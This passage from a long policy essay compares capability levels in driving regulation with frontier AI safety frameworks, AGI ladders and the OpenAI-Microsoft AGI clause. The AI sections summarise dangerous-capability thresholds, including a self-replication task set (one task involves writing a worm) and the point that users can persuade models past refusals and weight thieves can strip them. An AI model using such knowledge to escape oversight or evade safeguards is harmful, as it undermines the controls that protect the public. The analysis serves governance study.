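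NHTSA does not regard any of this as a failure of the order. It describes the order as an early warning that helps investigators decide where to look, and says that producing "apples-to-apples" scorecards is not its purpose. The agency can ask for mileage or the exact SAE level once it opens an investigation. This design is reasonable for finding defects, but it gives the public very little information about whether level 4 taxis are safer than level 2 cars.

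### Liability at level 3

Paying for a crash can cost a company far more than the staff time needed to report it. At level 3, the person in the driving seat no longer has to watch the road.

German law handled this change without using SAE's numbers. Since 2017 its Road Traffic Act has allowed drivers to turn their attention away from traffic while a sufficiently automated system drives. They must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system signals them to, or when it obviously can no longer handle the situation. The maker must make a binding declaration in the system's description that the car meets the statutory conditions, so the scheme still relies partly on the maker's own statement. The owner, and in practice the owner's insurer, remains strictly liable to a victim whether a person or the system was driving. The driver's personal liability does change, because it depends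 on fault, and it is hard to fault a driver for looking away when the law allowed it.

Under UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane-keeping systems, if the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins an emergency stopping manoeuvre, unless something has failed severely. The SAE standard specifies only "several seconds" after a request. The maker can't sell the system until an approval authority is satisfied that it complies with the regulation. The first version covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

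Neither rule fully settles who pays. Mercedes-Benz said it would take responsibility if Drive Pilot, its level 3 system, failed, but not if the driver had neglected a duty of care. MacRae and Khan (2023), in *SAE J3016 Fifty shades of gray from L2 to L3*, ask what such a duty could mean for someone whom the system has relieved of driving, and who would decide after a crash. The German rule partly answers this by listing what the driver must still notice, but courts will have to work out the rest.

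In the same publication, Jeremy Carlson, an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, says many carmakers told his firm that they had level 3 systems ready for use at up to 130 km/h. Some would not sell them because most national regulators had not settled who would be liable. These carmakers could instead sell the car with an enhanced level 2 system, often advertised as "level 2 plus", and upgrade it to level 3 later with a software update. His firm forecast that sales of level 2 plus would be 15 times those of level 3 by the end of the decade.

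This is a consultancy's account of private conversations in 2023, and Carlson also attributes the preference to research suggesting that no handover time is long enough for a distracted driver. But if even some makers held back a working level 3 system because of liability, the legal duty was determining which level their cars were labelled. A regulator who counts level 3 cars to measure the technology's progress would then be counting legal decisions as well as engineering ones.

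Chinese carmakers went further in the same direction. Owen Chen, another of the firm's analysts, reported that they had paid much less attention to the SAE standard since 2020 and were developing "Navigate on Autopilot" features, which follow a route through motorway or city traffic while the driver keeps their hands on the wheel. According to Chen, Chinese legal requirements did not permit hands-off driving at level 2, so "level 2 plus" meant something different in China than elsewhere. Huawei's Yu Chengdong promised customers an "L2.9999 experience", a joking description of a system that provides almost all of the automation but leaves the driver responsible.

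### Britain's two-part test

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary, not the maker, makes the final decision on whether a vehicle counts as self-driving, and may authorise it only if it passes a two-part statutory test. First, someone must have designed or adapted it to travel autonomously, meaning that equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene at once. Second, it must be able to travel autonomously in a safe and legal way. Once the government has authorised a car, the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for many offences that arise from how the car drives itself.

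The second part of the test stops a maker from shifting blame away from the driver just by announcing that its car is level 3 or 4. The first part still depends on the maker's intention, so a car designed for an attentive driver fails the test however well it drives, and its driver keeps the usual responsibilities. The Act therefore does little about a company that chooses to claim less than its software can do, as Carlson's carmakers were doing.

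### Tesla's product names

A company that wants few duties and more sales has a reason to understate its feature's capability to regulators and overstate it to customers. California limits such overstatement through a regulation adopted in 2018, which bars manufacturers from describing a vehicle as autonomous unless it meets the state's definition.

In May 2018, the Center for Auto Safety and another consumer group cited the new rule in a joint complaint to the DMV (Center for Auto Safety, 2018). They argued that Tesla's marketing made cars with Autopilot seem autonomous, and that owners were likely to drive less carefully as a result. Tesla's later letters to the DMV supported part of this case. By insisting that none of its features made a car autonomous, Tesla avoided the permit rule but also conceded that it could not lawfully advertise the cars as autonomous.

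Enforcement took years. In the summer of 2022, the DMV accused Tesla of exaggerating what its software could do and asked for an administrative hearing, according to F&I and Showroom's *California DMV Accuses Tesla of Exaggerating Hands-free Driving Software Capabilities* (2022). SlashGear's *California Demands Tesla Stop Calling Its Cars 'Self-Driving'* reported that in December 2025, more than seven years after the consumer groups' complaint, the department declared that some of Tesla's messaging did not match what the cars could do. Tesla then avoided a halt to its California sales, according to Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026).

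The case concerned only Tesla's marketing. The DMV could have treated the same advertisements as evidence of what Tesla was designing the software to become, and asked whether the cars needed a permit, but its rules at the time made that difficult because they defined an autonomous test vehicle by its capabilities. When NHTSA renewed the crash-reporting order, it declined to address a comment about misleading names because marketing was outside the order's scope.

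### California's definition since 2026

On 28 April 2026 California adopted rules that attached more duties to the label "autonomous vehicle" and gave the DMV more say over it. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the manufacturer's duties. Before applying to deploy vehicles commercially, a manufacturer must test them with a safety driver and then without one, covering 50,000 miles in each phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles. It must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. It must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and direct its vehicles to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. The police can send the company a notice when one of its vehicles breaks a traffic law, and the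 DMV can limit a fleet's size, speed or area.

The reports also changed. Companies used to report every "disengagement", meaning each time a test car left autonomous mode, even if the driver was only being cautious. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* concludes that these figures gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies now report when a test driver takes over because the system failed, along with hard braking, immobilised vehicles and miles travelled. The mileage figures fill one of the gaps in NHTSA's data, at least for cars above the boundary. A company could improve its published record under the old system by telling test drivers to intervene less, and under the new one it has some discretion over what counts as a failure.

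The maker of a level 2 feature has none of these duties, so the definition of an autonomous vehicle matters more than before. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* now defines one as a vehicle "capable or designed with the goal of" operating at levels 3, 4 or 5. To decide whether a car's features meet the definition, the DMV may use any relevant information, including demonstrations, reports from other agencies and media coverage. The order removes the old exclusion for driver-assistance systems. It also refers only to the April 2021 edition of the SAE standard, whereas the old definition accepted the standard "as may be revised", which would have let a committee of engineers change California's legal definition.

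Britain requires both intention and ability, so a maker can stay outside the definition by disclaiming the intention. California's use of "or" is potentially the largest change, because it appears to cover a car that meets either condition. On a broad reading, that would include a capable car whose manual tells the driver to watch the road, and an immature system whose maker publicly promises it will one day drive alone. Tesla's FSD could fit the second description.

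A narrower reading may be the better one legally. Another part of the definition covers only vehicles with an automated driving system, which must meet SAE's description of levels 3 to 5. Since SAE's levels follow the maker's intention, a feature designed for an attentive driver would still be level 2, and California's "or" would change nothing. The DMV would have gained the power to collect evidence of that intention, but the intention would still decide the level. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explains that the department wanted to be able to determine for itself whether a vehicle is subject to the rules. The power still has some value for that purpose, because a chief executive's public promises are evidence of design intent, just as an owner's manual is.

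Driverless taxis are easier to classify. If a company, including Tesla, designs a taxi service to run with nobody at the wheel, the service falls into the higher group under both the federal order and California's rules, even while an employee rides along to supervise. In California, the service must also meet the Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements for robotaxi companies, which the new rules don't change, as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes. The same company's customer cars can use similar software but remain at level 2, with far fewer duties.

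Federal law could replace much of this. NHTSA says a key principle of its automated vehicle policy is to supplant "an onerous patchwork of State laws and regulations". A bill in the House of Representatives, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would set federal safety standards and strengthen NHTSA's authority, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that NHTSA has withdrawn AV STEP, its proposed national programme for automated vehicles.

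## 2023 and 2024: the first safety levels and capability thresholds at AI laboratories

AI laboratories wrote both their capability levels and the duties attached to them, whereas road regulators mostly attached duties to levels that a committee of engineers had defined. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three have since replaced these texts. Anthropic had reached version 3.3 by May 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists version 2 of OpenAI's policy.

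### If this capability, then these safeguards

All three policies contain what the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) calls if-then commitments. A developer names a dangerous capability in advance, along with the safeguards that must be in place once a model has it. If the safeguards aren't ready in time, the developer delays the model's release or stops developing it. METR introduced the idea in 2023, with help from Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie paper.

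In Karnofsky's worked example, the capability, which he calls a tripwire, is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. To make this less vague, he suggests that the person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and that a substantial chance might mean more than 10%. Once a model can do this, its developer may offer it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that can't meet both conditions should not release the model or even keep it. Both are necessary because users can persuade a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, and anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals altogether.

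Karnofsky presents the arrangement as a compromise. People who think the capability will arrive soon can expect safeguards soon, and those who doubt it ever will can expect the arrangement to require little beyond testing. But the compromise works only if tests can show when the capability has arrived, and nobody can run the decisive experiment of giving novices a model and seeing whether they build and release a weapon. Most tests in 2024 were much easier, such as answering questions about biology. A model that does badly on those probably can't replace an expert adviser, but even one that does well may still be far from able to.

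Karnofsky concedes that it will probably never be possible to rule out a tripwire capability completely. He also doesn't expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and thinks regulation will eventually have to back those commitments.

### What Anthropic borrowed from biosafety levels

Anthropic (2023) modelled its AI Safety Levels "loosely" on the US government's biosafety levels, which are sets of precautions for handling dangerous biological materials. ASL-3 is likewise, strictly speaking, a set of safeguards, and "ASL-3 model" is shorthand for a model capable enough to need them. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

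The analogy with biosafety levels fails on timing. Public bodies classify a known pathogen before a laboratory starts work on it, so the laboratory can prepare the right containment first. An AI company creates the hazard itself and learns what the system can do only during or after training. Anthropic acknowledged that even the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, whereas its own higher levels described systems that nobody had built. It compared the task to "building the airplane while flying it".

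A public body assigns levels to pathogens, but AI models were classified by the companies that wanted to sell them, so the analogy fails here too. Anthropic took advice from outside experts on its tests and committed to external reviews of its security, but it classified its own models.

A model's level could also fall. Anthropic measured risk against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks, so a model might drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if defences against biological attack improved. It excluded rival companies' language models from the comparison to avoid a "race to the bottom" in which each company could cite the others' dangerous products as its baseline. When it announced the policy, Anthropic (2023) said it expected to revise its system rapidly, unlike the "relatively stable" biosafety system.

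### Anthropic's policy of September 2023

ASL-1 was for systems that obviously posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 was for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities, but whose abilities were too unreliable or too close to what a search engine offers to add much risk. Anthropic classified Claude 2 as ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models with abilities that Anthropic thought the next generation might have. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model.

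One of the two ways a model could reach ASL-3 was if access to it would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm", meaning on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic gave no figure for "substantially" and was still working with outside experts to develop tests for biological weapons risks.

The other threshold was a model's early ability to copy itself and keep running without human help, and its definition was much more exact. The model had to pass at least half of a set of tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours, and it passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries. Anthropic listed five placeholder tasks, including writing a simple worm to spread across poorly protected test machines and adding a feature to an open-source web framework. With five tasks, three successes in fifty attempts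 could have been enough to require ASL-3 safeguards.

The level depended on what a model could do with its refusals removed, because someone who stole the weights could probably undo its safety training for less than 1% of the cost of training the model.

Anthropic committed to testing for the next safety level after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months. Effective compute is roughly the computation a model would have needed if training methods had not improved, so a better algorithm counts as extra computation. The three-monthly tests were meant to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools.

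If a test came out positive and the security measures for ASL-3 were not ready, Anthropic had to pause training and find out how serious the result was. There were three possible outcomes:

- The test had been too cautious. Anthropic would write a new one and update the policy before it resumed training.
- The model was close to ASL-3. Training would stay paused until the security measures were in place. These had to make theft of the weights unlikely for criminals and terrorists, and expensive for states.
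- The model had already passed the line. Anthropic would lock down the weights at once and convene senior staff, including the chief executive, to decide whether to delete them.

Before an ASL-3 model could be released, world-class experts also had to attack it with all its safeguards switched on and fail to get help that would significantly enable a catastrophe.

The board had to approve any changes to the policy, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of the company's governing bodies. A Responsible Scaling Officer checked compliance and reported to both every quarter. A pause could end if a test was judged too cautious. The policy did not specify who would make that judgment, though the board had to approve the rewritten policy before training could restart.

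### OpenAI's framework of December 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) assigned each model one of four levels in each of four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. In the CBRN category, the level depended on how skilled the model's user had to be and how new and dangerous the threat was.

| Level | What the model can do in the CBRN category | If the rating stands after safeguards |
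| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Give information about as useful as textbooks and search engines | OpenAI may release it |
| Medium | Give existing experts meaningfully better help with a known threat | OpenAI may release it |
| High | Enable an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or help anyone with basic training to create a threat | No release, but development may continue |
| Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, help anyone at all to create a known one, or complete the engineering itself when connected to laboratory equipment | No further development, except to make it safer |

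Under OpenAI's definition, a model could reach High by offering "meaningfully improved assistance" to "anyone with basic training in a relevant field". OpenAI gave an introductory undergraduate biology course as an example of basic training, so a tester would know whom to recruit for an experiment but not how much improvement counted as meaningful. OpenAI called its own thresholds "speculative", and its sample scorecard had an X in place of many of the figures.

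OpenAI rated each model twice, before and after adding safeguards. A High rating before safeguards required tighter security against theft. The rating after safeguards determined whether OpenAI could release the model. OpenAI could therefore still release a model capable of helping a biology student make a weapon if safeguards brought its rating down to Medium. OpenAI noted that limiting access to trusted customers might lower the rating enough.

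OpenAI was to run tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. A forecast could also trigger its duties. In one of its example scenarios, staff discover a much better prompting technique and project that a model will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months, when its training finishes. The company stops training until it has safeguards that would keep the rating at High or below. This is potentially the earliest trigger in the three policies, since it requires no test of the finished model. But it takes effect only if someone accepts the forecast, and a company that wants to continue training has a reason to doubt it.

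The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chose, would accept or reject it. A Safety Advisory Group, whose members the leadership appointed, made recommendations, but the leadership could decide without the group. The board could reverse any decision.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the framework in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* but found it very vague in several places and dependent on OpenAI honouring its spirit. He also thought the thresholds for Critical, the only level at which training had to stop, were too high. If he was right, OpenAI could have gone on improving a model that was already dangerous to possess, with only its security measures to prevent theft.

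### Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) introduced Critical Capability Levels. To set each level, the company worked out how a model might cause severe harm and then identified the minimum capability the model would need to do so. The framework listed seven levels, covering autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research.

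One biosecurity CCL applied to a model capable of "significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats", if this could increase the person's ability to cause severe harm "compared to other means". All three companies had set a threshold for helping people without deep expertise, and each used a different undefined adverb: "substantially", "meaningfully" and "significantly". Google DeepMind's baseline was also looser than Anthropic's. "Other means" could include rival AI models, and if it did, a model that was only as dangerous as its competitors would stay below the threshold.

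The company aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) reproduces the company's rough estimate that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

A positive result on these "early warning evaluations" required a response plan. The announcement, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), added that the plan should weigh the overall balance of benefits and risks. Google DeepMind had defined five levels of security, from ordinary industry practice to hardware that keeps the weights out of human reach, and four levels of protection for released models, but it did not assign any of them to a CCL. The Carnegie Endowment paper points out that Anthropic and OpenAI had both specified which safeguards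 went with which capabilities, while Google DeepMind would decide case by case. The company said it would draw up such a mapping later.

In May 2024, Google DeepMind specified which abilities worried it, but not what it would have to do if a model had one of them. If a model triggered the warning before its safeguards were ready, the company would either pause development or release, or "implement additional protocols", such as a more precise test. It did not name who would choose between these options or approve the response plan, and it did not expect the framework to be fully in operation until early 2025.

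### The safety buffer

A model in training can cross a capability threshold between two rounds of testing, so Anthropic built in a safety buffer. It designed its tests to trigger at a lower level of ability than the one it was worried about, and aimed for a gap equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. Because it tested after every fourfold increase, a model should not have been able to cross the whole gap between tests.

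For example, if a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, a test with a sixfold buffer turns positive at 100. A model tested at 99 units gets a negative result, but the next test, at 396 units, is positive and training stops before 600. With a threefold buffer, the test would turn positive at 200. A model tested at 199 units would get a negative result and would already be dangerous by its next test, at 796. The buffer therefore has to be larger than the interval between tests, and the difference gives the testers time to finish while training continues.

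Google DeepMind's buffer was at least sixfold, according to a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*. Its testing interval was also sixfold. With the minimum buffer, the model tested at 99 units would next be tested at 594, leaving almost no time to run that test. OpenAI did not specify a buffer size and relied on forecasts and more frequent tests.

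A buffer requires a developer to add safeguards or pause before its model is dangerous. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), which proposes criteria for outsiders to judge these policies, counts safety margins as a sign of a robust framework but warns that the burden may outweigh the reduction in risk. Measurement is a larger problem. To set a sixfold buffer, a company has to know what a model would score on its biology test with one-sixth of the compute that would make it dangerous. That requires a reliable relationship between compute and dangerous ability, and an estimate of where the danger begins, but Anthropic committed to the sixfold figure before it had either.

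### Anthropic's review of its first year

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced the original on 15 October 2024. Alongside it, Anthropic published a short review of how well it had kept to the old policy and reported four shortfalls.

Anthropic had finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. It said the delay had allowed better testing and that the policy had defined the interval ambiguously. The 2023 text required an evaluation "every 3 months" without specifying whether the company had to start or finish it within that time.

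Anthropic had also replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without updating the policy. The old text was unclear about whether it could. The appendix warned that the tasks would "almost certainly change substantially", which suggests that staff were free to improve them. But the definition of ASL-3 referred to the tasks listed in that appendix, so replacing them changed where ASL-3 began, and changes to the policy needed the board's approval. Anthropic believed that the new tasks better tested the same two-to-eight-hour standard.

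Some evaluations had left out basic methods of drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. This could have been the most serious of the four, because a test without these methods may give a low score to a model that has the dangerous ability, so the duty starts late or not at all. Anthropic considered it unlikely that the evaluations had greatly underestimated the model's ability.

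For one area of risk, which it did not name, Anthropic had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not confidently predict how far a model was from the capability threshold, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. It argued that this posed little risk while abilities were improving smoothly with scale, but accepted that it might need proper predictions later.

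Anthropic judged that none of the four had posed more than minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of compliance. The new policy clarified the testing interval and lengthened it from three months to six, to avoid rushed testing. The change is defensible, because a hurried test that misses an ability does more harm than a thorough one that finishes a little late. But a three-day overrun is weak evidence that the interval needed to be three months longer. If a model gains a dangerous ability through fine-tuning or better tools just after a test, the longer interval can delay safeguards by up to three more months.

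Three of the shortfalls involved exact terms: a deadline, a list of tasks and a sixfold margin. Anthropic chose all three before it had much experience of testing, and it missed or changed each of them within a year. But because the terms were exact, the company could tell that it had fallen short, and readers of its review could judge how much that mattered. They could not check in the same way whether Anthropic had kept its commitment to act when a model would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophe.

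## 2023 to 2026: ladders towards general intelligence and a contract that depended on reaching it

In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), several of them at Google DeepMind, proposed a ladder for measuring progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that is at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The ladder imposed no safeguards, and it appeared six months before Google DeepMind published its safety framework. The researchers compared nine existing definitions of AGI and decided that a series of levels would be more useful than a single threshold. They modelled the ladder on the SAE driving levels, which they thought had made discussions of policy and progress clearer.

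### A grid of performance and generality

Morris and colleagues rate a system on two scales. Performance is how well it does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. Level 0, below the levels in the table, is for software that isn't AI, such as a calculator.

| Level | Standard | Narrow systems in 2023 | General systems in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
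| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

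"Skilled adults" are people who already have the skill being tested. Testers would compare a model's English writing with that of literate, fluent speakers rather than everyone's. The choice of comparison group matters a great deal for a skill like programming, which most adults don't have.

A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Physical tasks are not required. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore rated these models Emerging AGI.

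They did not list the tasks or specify how many a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but below 100%, and left the figure to future research. That figure could affect a model's rating as much as the model's abilities do. Suppose a model takes 100 tests and reaches the 99th percentile on 55 of them, the 90th on 75 and the 50th on 92. If it only has to meet a level's standard on a simple majority of tests, it is a Virtuoso AGI. If it has to do so on 70 tests, it is an Expert AGI; at 90 tests it is Competent, and at 95 only Emerging.

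Later critics found other gaps. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which proposes a way to settle disputes about AGI, credits the grid with treating generality explicitly but finds that the percentiles need to be specified further. It adds that no fixed procedure governs changes to the levels or tests, and that revision remains tied to the laboratory that wrote them. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) proposed replacing the two columns with five levels of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), these levels depend on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are.

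Morris and colleagues associated risks with the levels, expecting job losses at Expert AGI and the most extreme dangers at Virtuoso and above. They also suggested that an AGI benchmark could include tests matched to Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which would link their ladder to particular safeguards. But they required no safeguards themselves, so a developer disputing its rating had only prestige at stake.

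### Autonomy as a separate scale

The grid measures what a system can do. Morris and colleagues added six levels of autonomy to describe how people use it: no AI, tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. A consultant acts only when a person asks, while an agent acts entirely on its own. Greater capability makes higher autonomy practical, but designers may still choose a lower level.

Under the SAE driving standard, the same software can be level 2 in a customer's car and level 4 in a taxi. Morris and colleagues would give the software the same performance rating in both cars but a different autonomy level in each, so a company could not lower the performance rating by telling users to supervise.

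The rating can still overstate what users get. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert, but thought it might be only Competent in practice because most people could not write the prompts that produced its best work.

### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI showed its staff a different ladder on 9 July 2024, and Bloomberg reported it two days later. The stages, as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) and by PYMNTS, were:

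1. Chatbots, which hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate.
3. Agents, which can spend several days acting for a user.
4. Innovators, which can help with invention.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of a whole organisation.

OpenAI put itself at level 1 and believed it was close to level 2. Goldman (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* that the scale did not include AGI, which OpenAI was founded to build.

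Each of these stages describes a kind of work, whereas Google DeepMind's levels describe a standard of performance. As reported, the stages came with no measure of how often a system must succeed, so it is unclear whether a model that acts for three days and usually fails is an agent, and almost any good research software can "help with invention". The stages are also not obviously in order of difficulty, since a system could make a discovery in mathematics without being able to run errands for several days.

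### Two definitions applied to the models of late 2026

Whether AGI has arrived depends on the definition, and by late 2026 two well-known ones gave different answers.

Competent AGI is defined by breadth, and Morris and colleagues thought this level matched most earlier ideas of AGI. The best models of late 2026 have a good claim to it because they outperform the median skilled adult at a wide range of written work, including mathematics, where models were weak in 2023. The main doubt is how well they learn new skills, an ability that Morris and colleagues treat as essential to generality. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, concedes that AI is still poor at learning, according to The Daily Star's 2026 column *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*.

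OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economic output, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The models of late 2026 don't meet this definition. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November post on the uneven abilities of its agents, estimated that they completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at about three-quarters of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models.

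These figures are a rough guide, since they come from one company and one kind of work, and staff choose which tasks to hand over. But AI research is done on computers by people who know the agents well, so if agents need help with more than half of such tasks, they are unlikely to outperform people on their own across most of the economy. Counting physical work would widen the gap, although Morris and colleagues doubted that OpenAI meant to include it, since the company had closed its robotics division in 2021.

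The two definitions therefore differ on reliability and independence. A model can be better than the median professional at most tasks and still need someone to choose the task, notice mistakes and check the result. Morris and colleagues matched OpenAI's definition to Virtuoso AGI, two levels above Competent. So a duty that began "at AGI" could already be in force or be years away, depending on which definition the drafters meant.

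Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has proposed a much stricter economic test. The Daily Star's column reports that he dismissed claims of AGI as "senseless benchmark hacking" and preferred to wait for the world economy to grow by 10% a year. This test would measure adoption as well as ability, because even a very capable model adds little to growth until businesses use it. Morris and colleagues left deployment out of their definition because laws and social resistance can delay it.

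More testing may not settle the matter. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update from METR, also found that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that there is no clear finish line for general intelligence, because models gain some abilities long before others, and that policy should instead depend on specific dangerous capabilities, namely sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. Company safety frameworks mostly take this approach, but for several years one of the industry's most valuable contracts depended on reaching general intelligence.

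### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI agreed to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI reached AGI. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (The Verge, 2026) reports that the contract defined AGI in almost the same words as the Charter.

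The Charter's definition of AGI is too vague to work well in a contract, though it may be adequate for a mission statement. It doesn't specify which work counts, whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, or how much supervision a "highly autonomous" system may need. OpenAI had a financial reason to interpret it loosely, since reaching AGI would free the company from obligations to its largest investor.

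The Information reported in December 2024 that, under a later agreement from 2023, OpenAI would reach AGI only once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, this requirement was added to the test about economically valuable work and did not replace it. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

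Profit is easier to measure than general intelligence, but it is not a reliable sign of it. A system that did one lucrative job could pass this part of the test without being general, while one that could do everything might fail if competitors offered the same thing and drove prices down. The reported wording also refers to the *ability* to generate profits. Accountants could check whether OpenAI had earned $100 billion, but deciding whether its systems were able to earn that much would require a forecast.

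The number may not have been fixed either. California Insider reported that evidence at the Musk trial included a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board. In the memo, the target return on Microsoft's $13 billion investment was $92 billion, rising with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid it. Four 20% increases would bring the target to about $191 billion, even without inflation. If the AGI test followed what investors were owed, the boundary would have risen every year regardless of what any model could do.

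### From a declaration to a panel to a calendar

OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement in October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would now have to verify the declaration. According to Microsoft (2025), OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or after 2030, whichever came first. But its rights to models and products would last until 2032 and include models built after AGI, so the new agreement removed the most drastic consequence of the original clause.

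The agreement also let Microsoft pursue AGI by itself or with other partners, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to limits on compute. The companies said only that these limits were much larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time.

The panel corrected a weakness by preventing OpenAI from ending its own obligations alone. But the companies did not name its members, and it could only check a declaration that OpenAI had chosen to make. On 27 February 2026, after OpenAI announced new funding and partners, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft stated jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached were unchanged, but they did not publish the definition.

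Two months later they removed most of its effect. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

| Term | October 2025 | Since April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Exclusive until AGI; rights last until 2032 | Non-exclusive, until 2032 |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, with a total cap |
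| Where OpenAI may offer its programming interface (API) | Only on Microsoft's Azure cloud until AGI, except for US national security customers | On any cloud |

Willison concluded that the clause no longer had any effect and noted that The Verge had come to the same view. He is probably right about the money, but the published summary of the amendment doesn't mention research methods, so the panel could conceivably still matter for those.

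OpenAI and Microsoft described the new terms as simpler and more predictable. Under the old terms, neither could know how long the payments would last. The companies had tried a verbal definition, a profit figure and a panel of experts before they replaced the milestone with dates.

Under the AGI clause, OpenAI also stood to gain from finding that it had reached the milestone, whereas under a safety framework it has to pay for more safeguards if it finds that a model is over a threshold. The other party to the contract had billions of dollars at stake and lawyers to contest a weak declaration. But nobody with comparable resources has a contractual right to contest OpenAI's finding that a model is below a safety threshold.

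OpenAI's contracts still include milestones. Of the $50 billion that Amazon agreed to invest in 2026, $35 billion depends on further conditions. Reaching one milestone could oblige Amazon to pay that $35 billion on five business days' notice. GeekWire reported that the public filing redacts the milestone's definition. The Verge and others guessed that it was AGI, but Mentat quotes Altman denying this: "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached."

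### OpenAI's research intern

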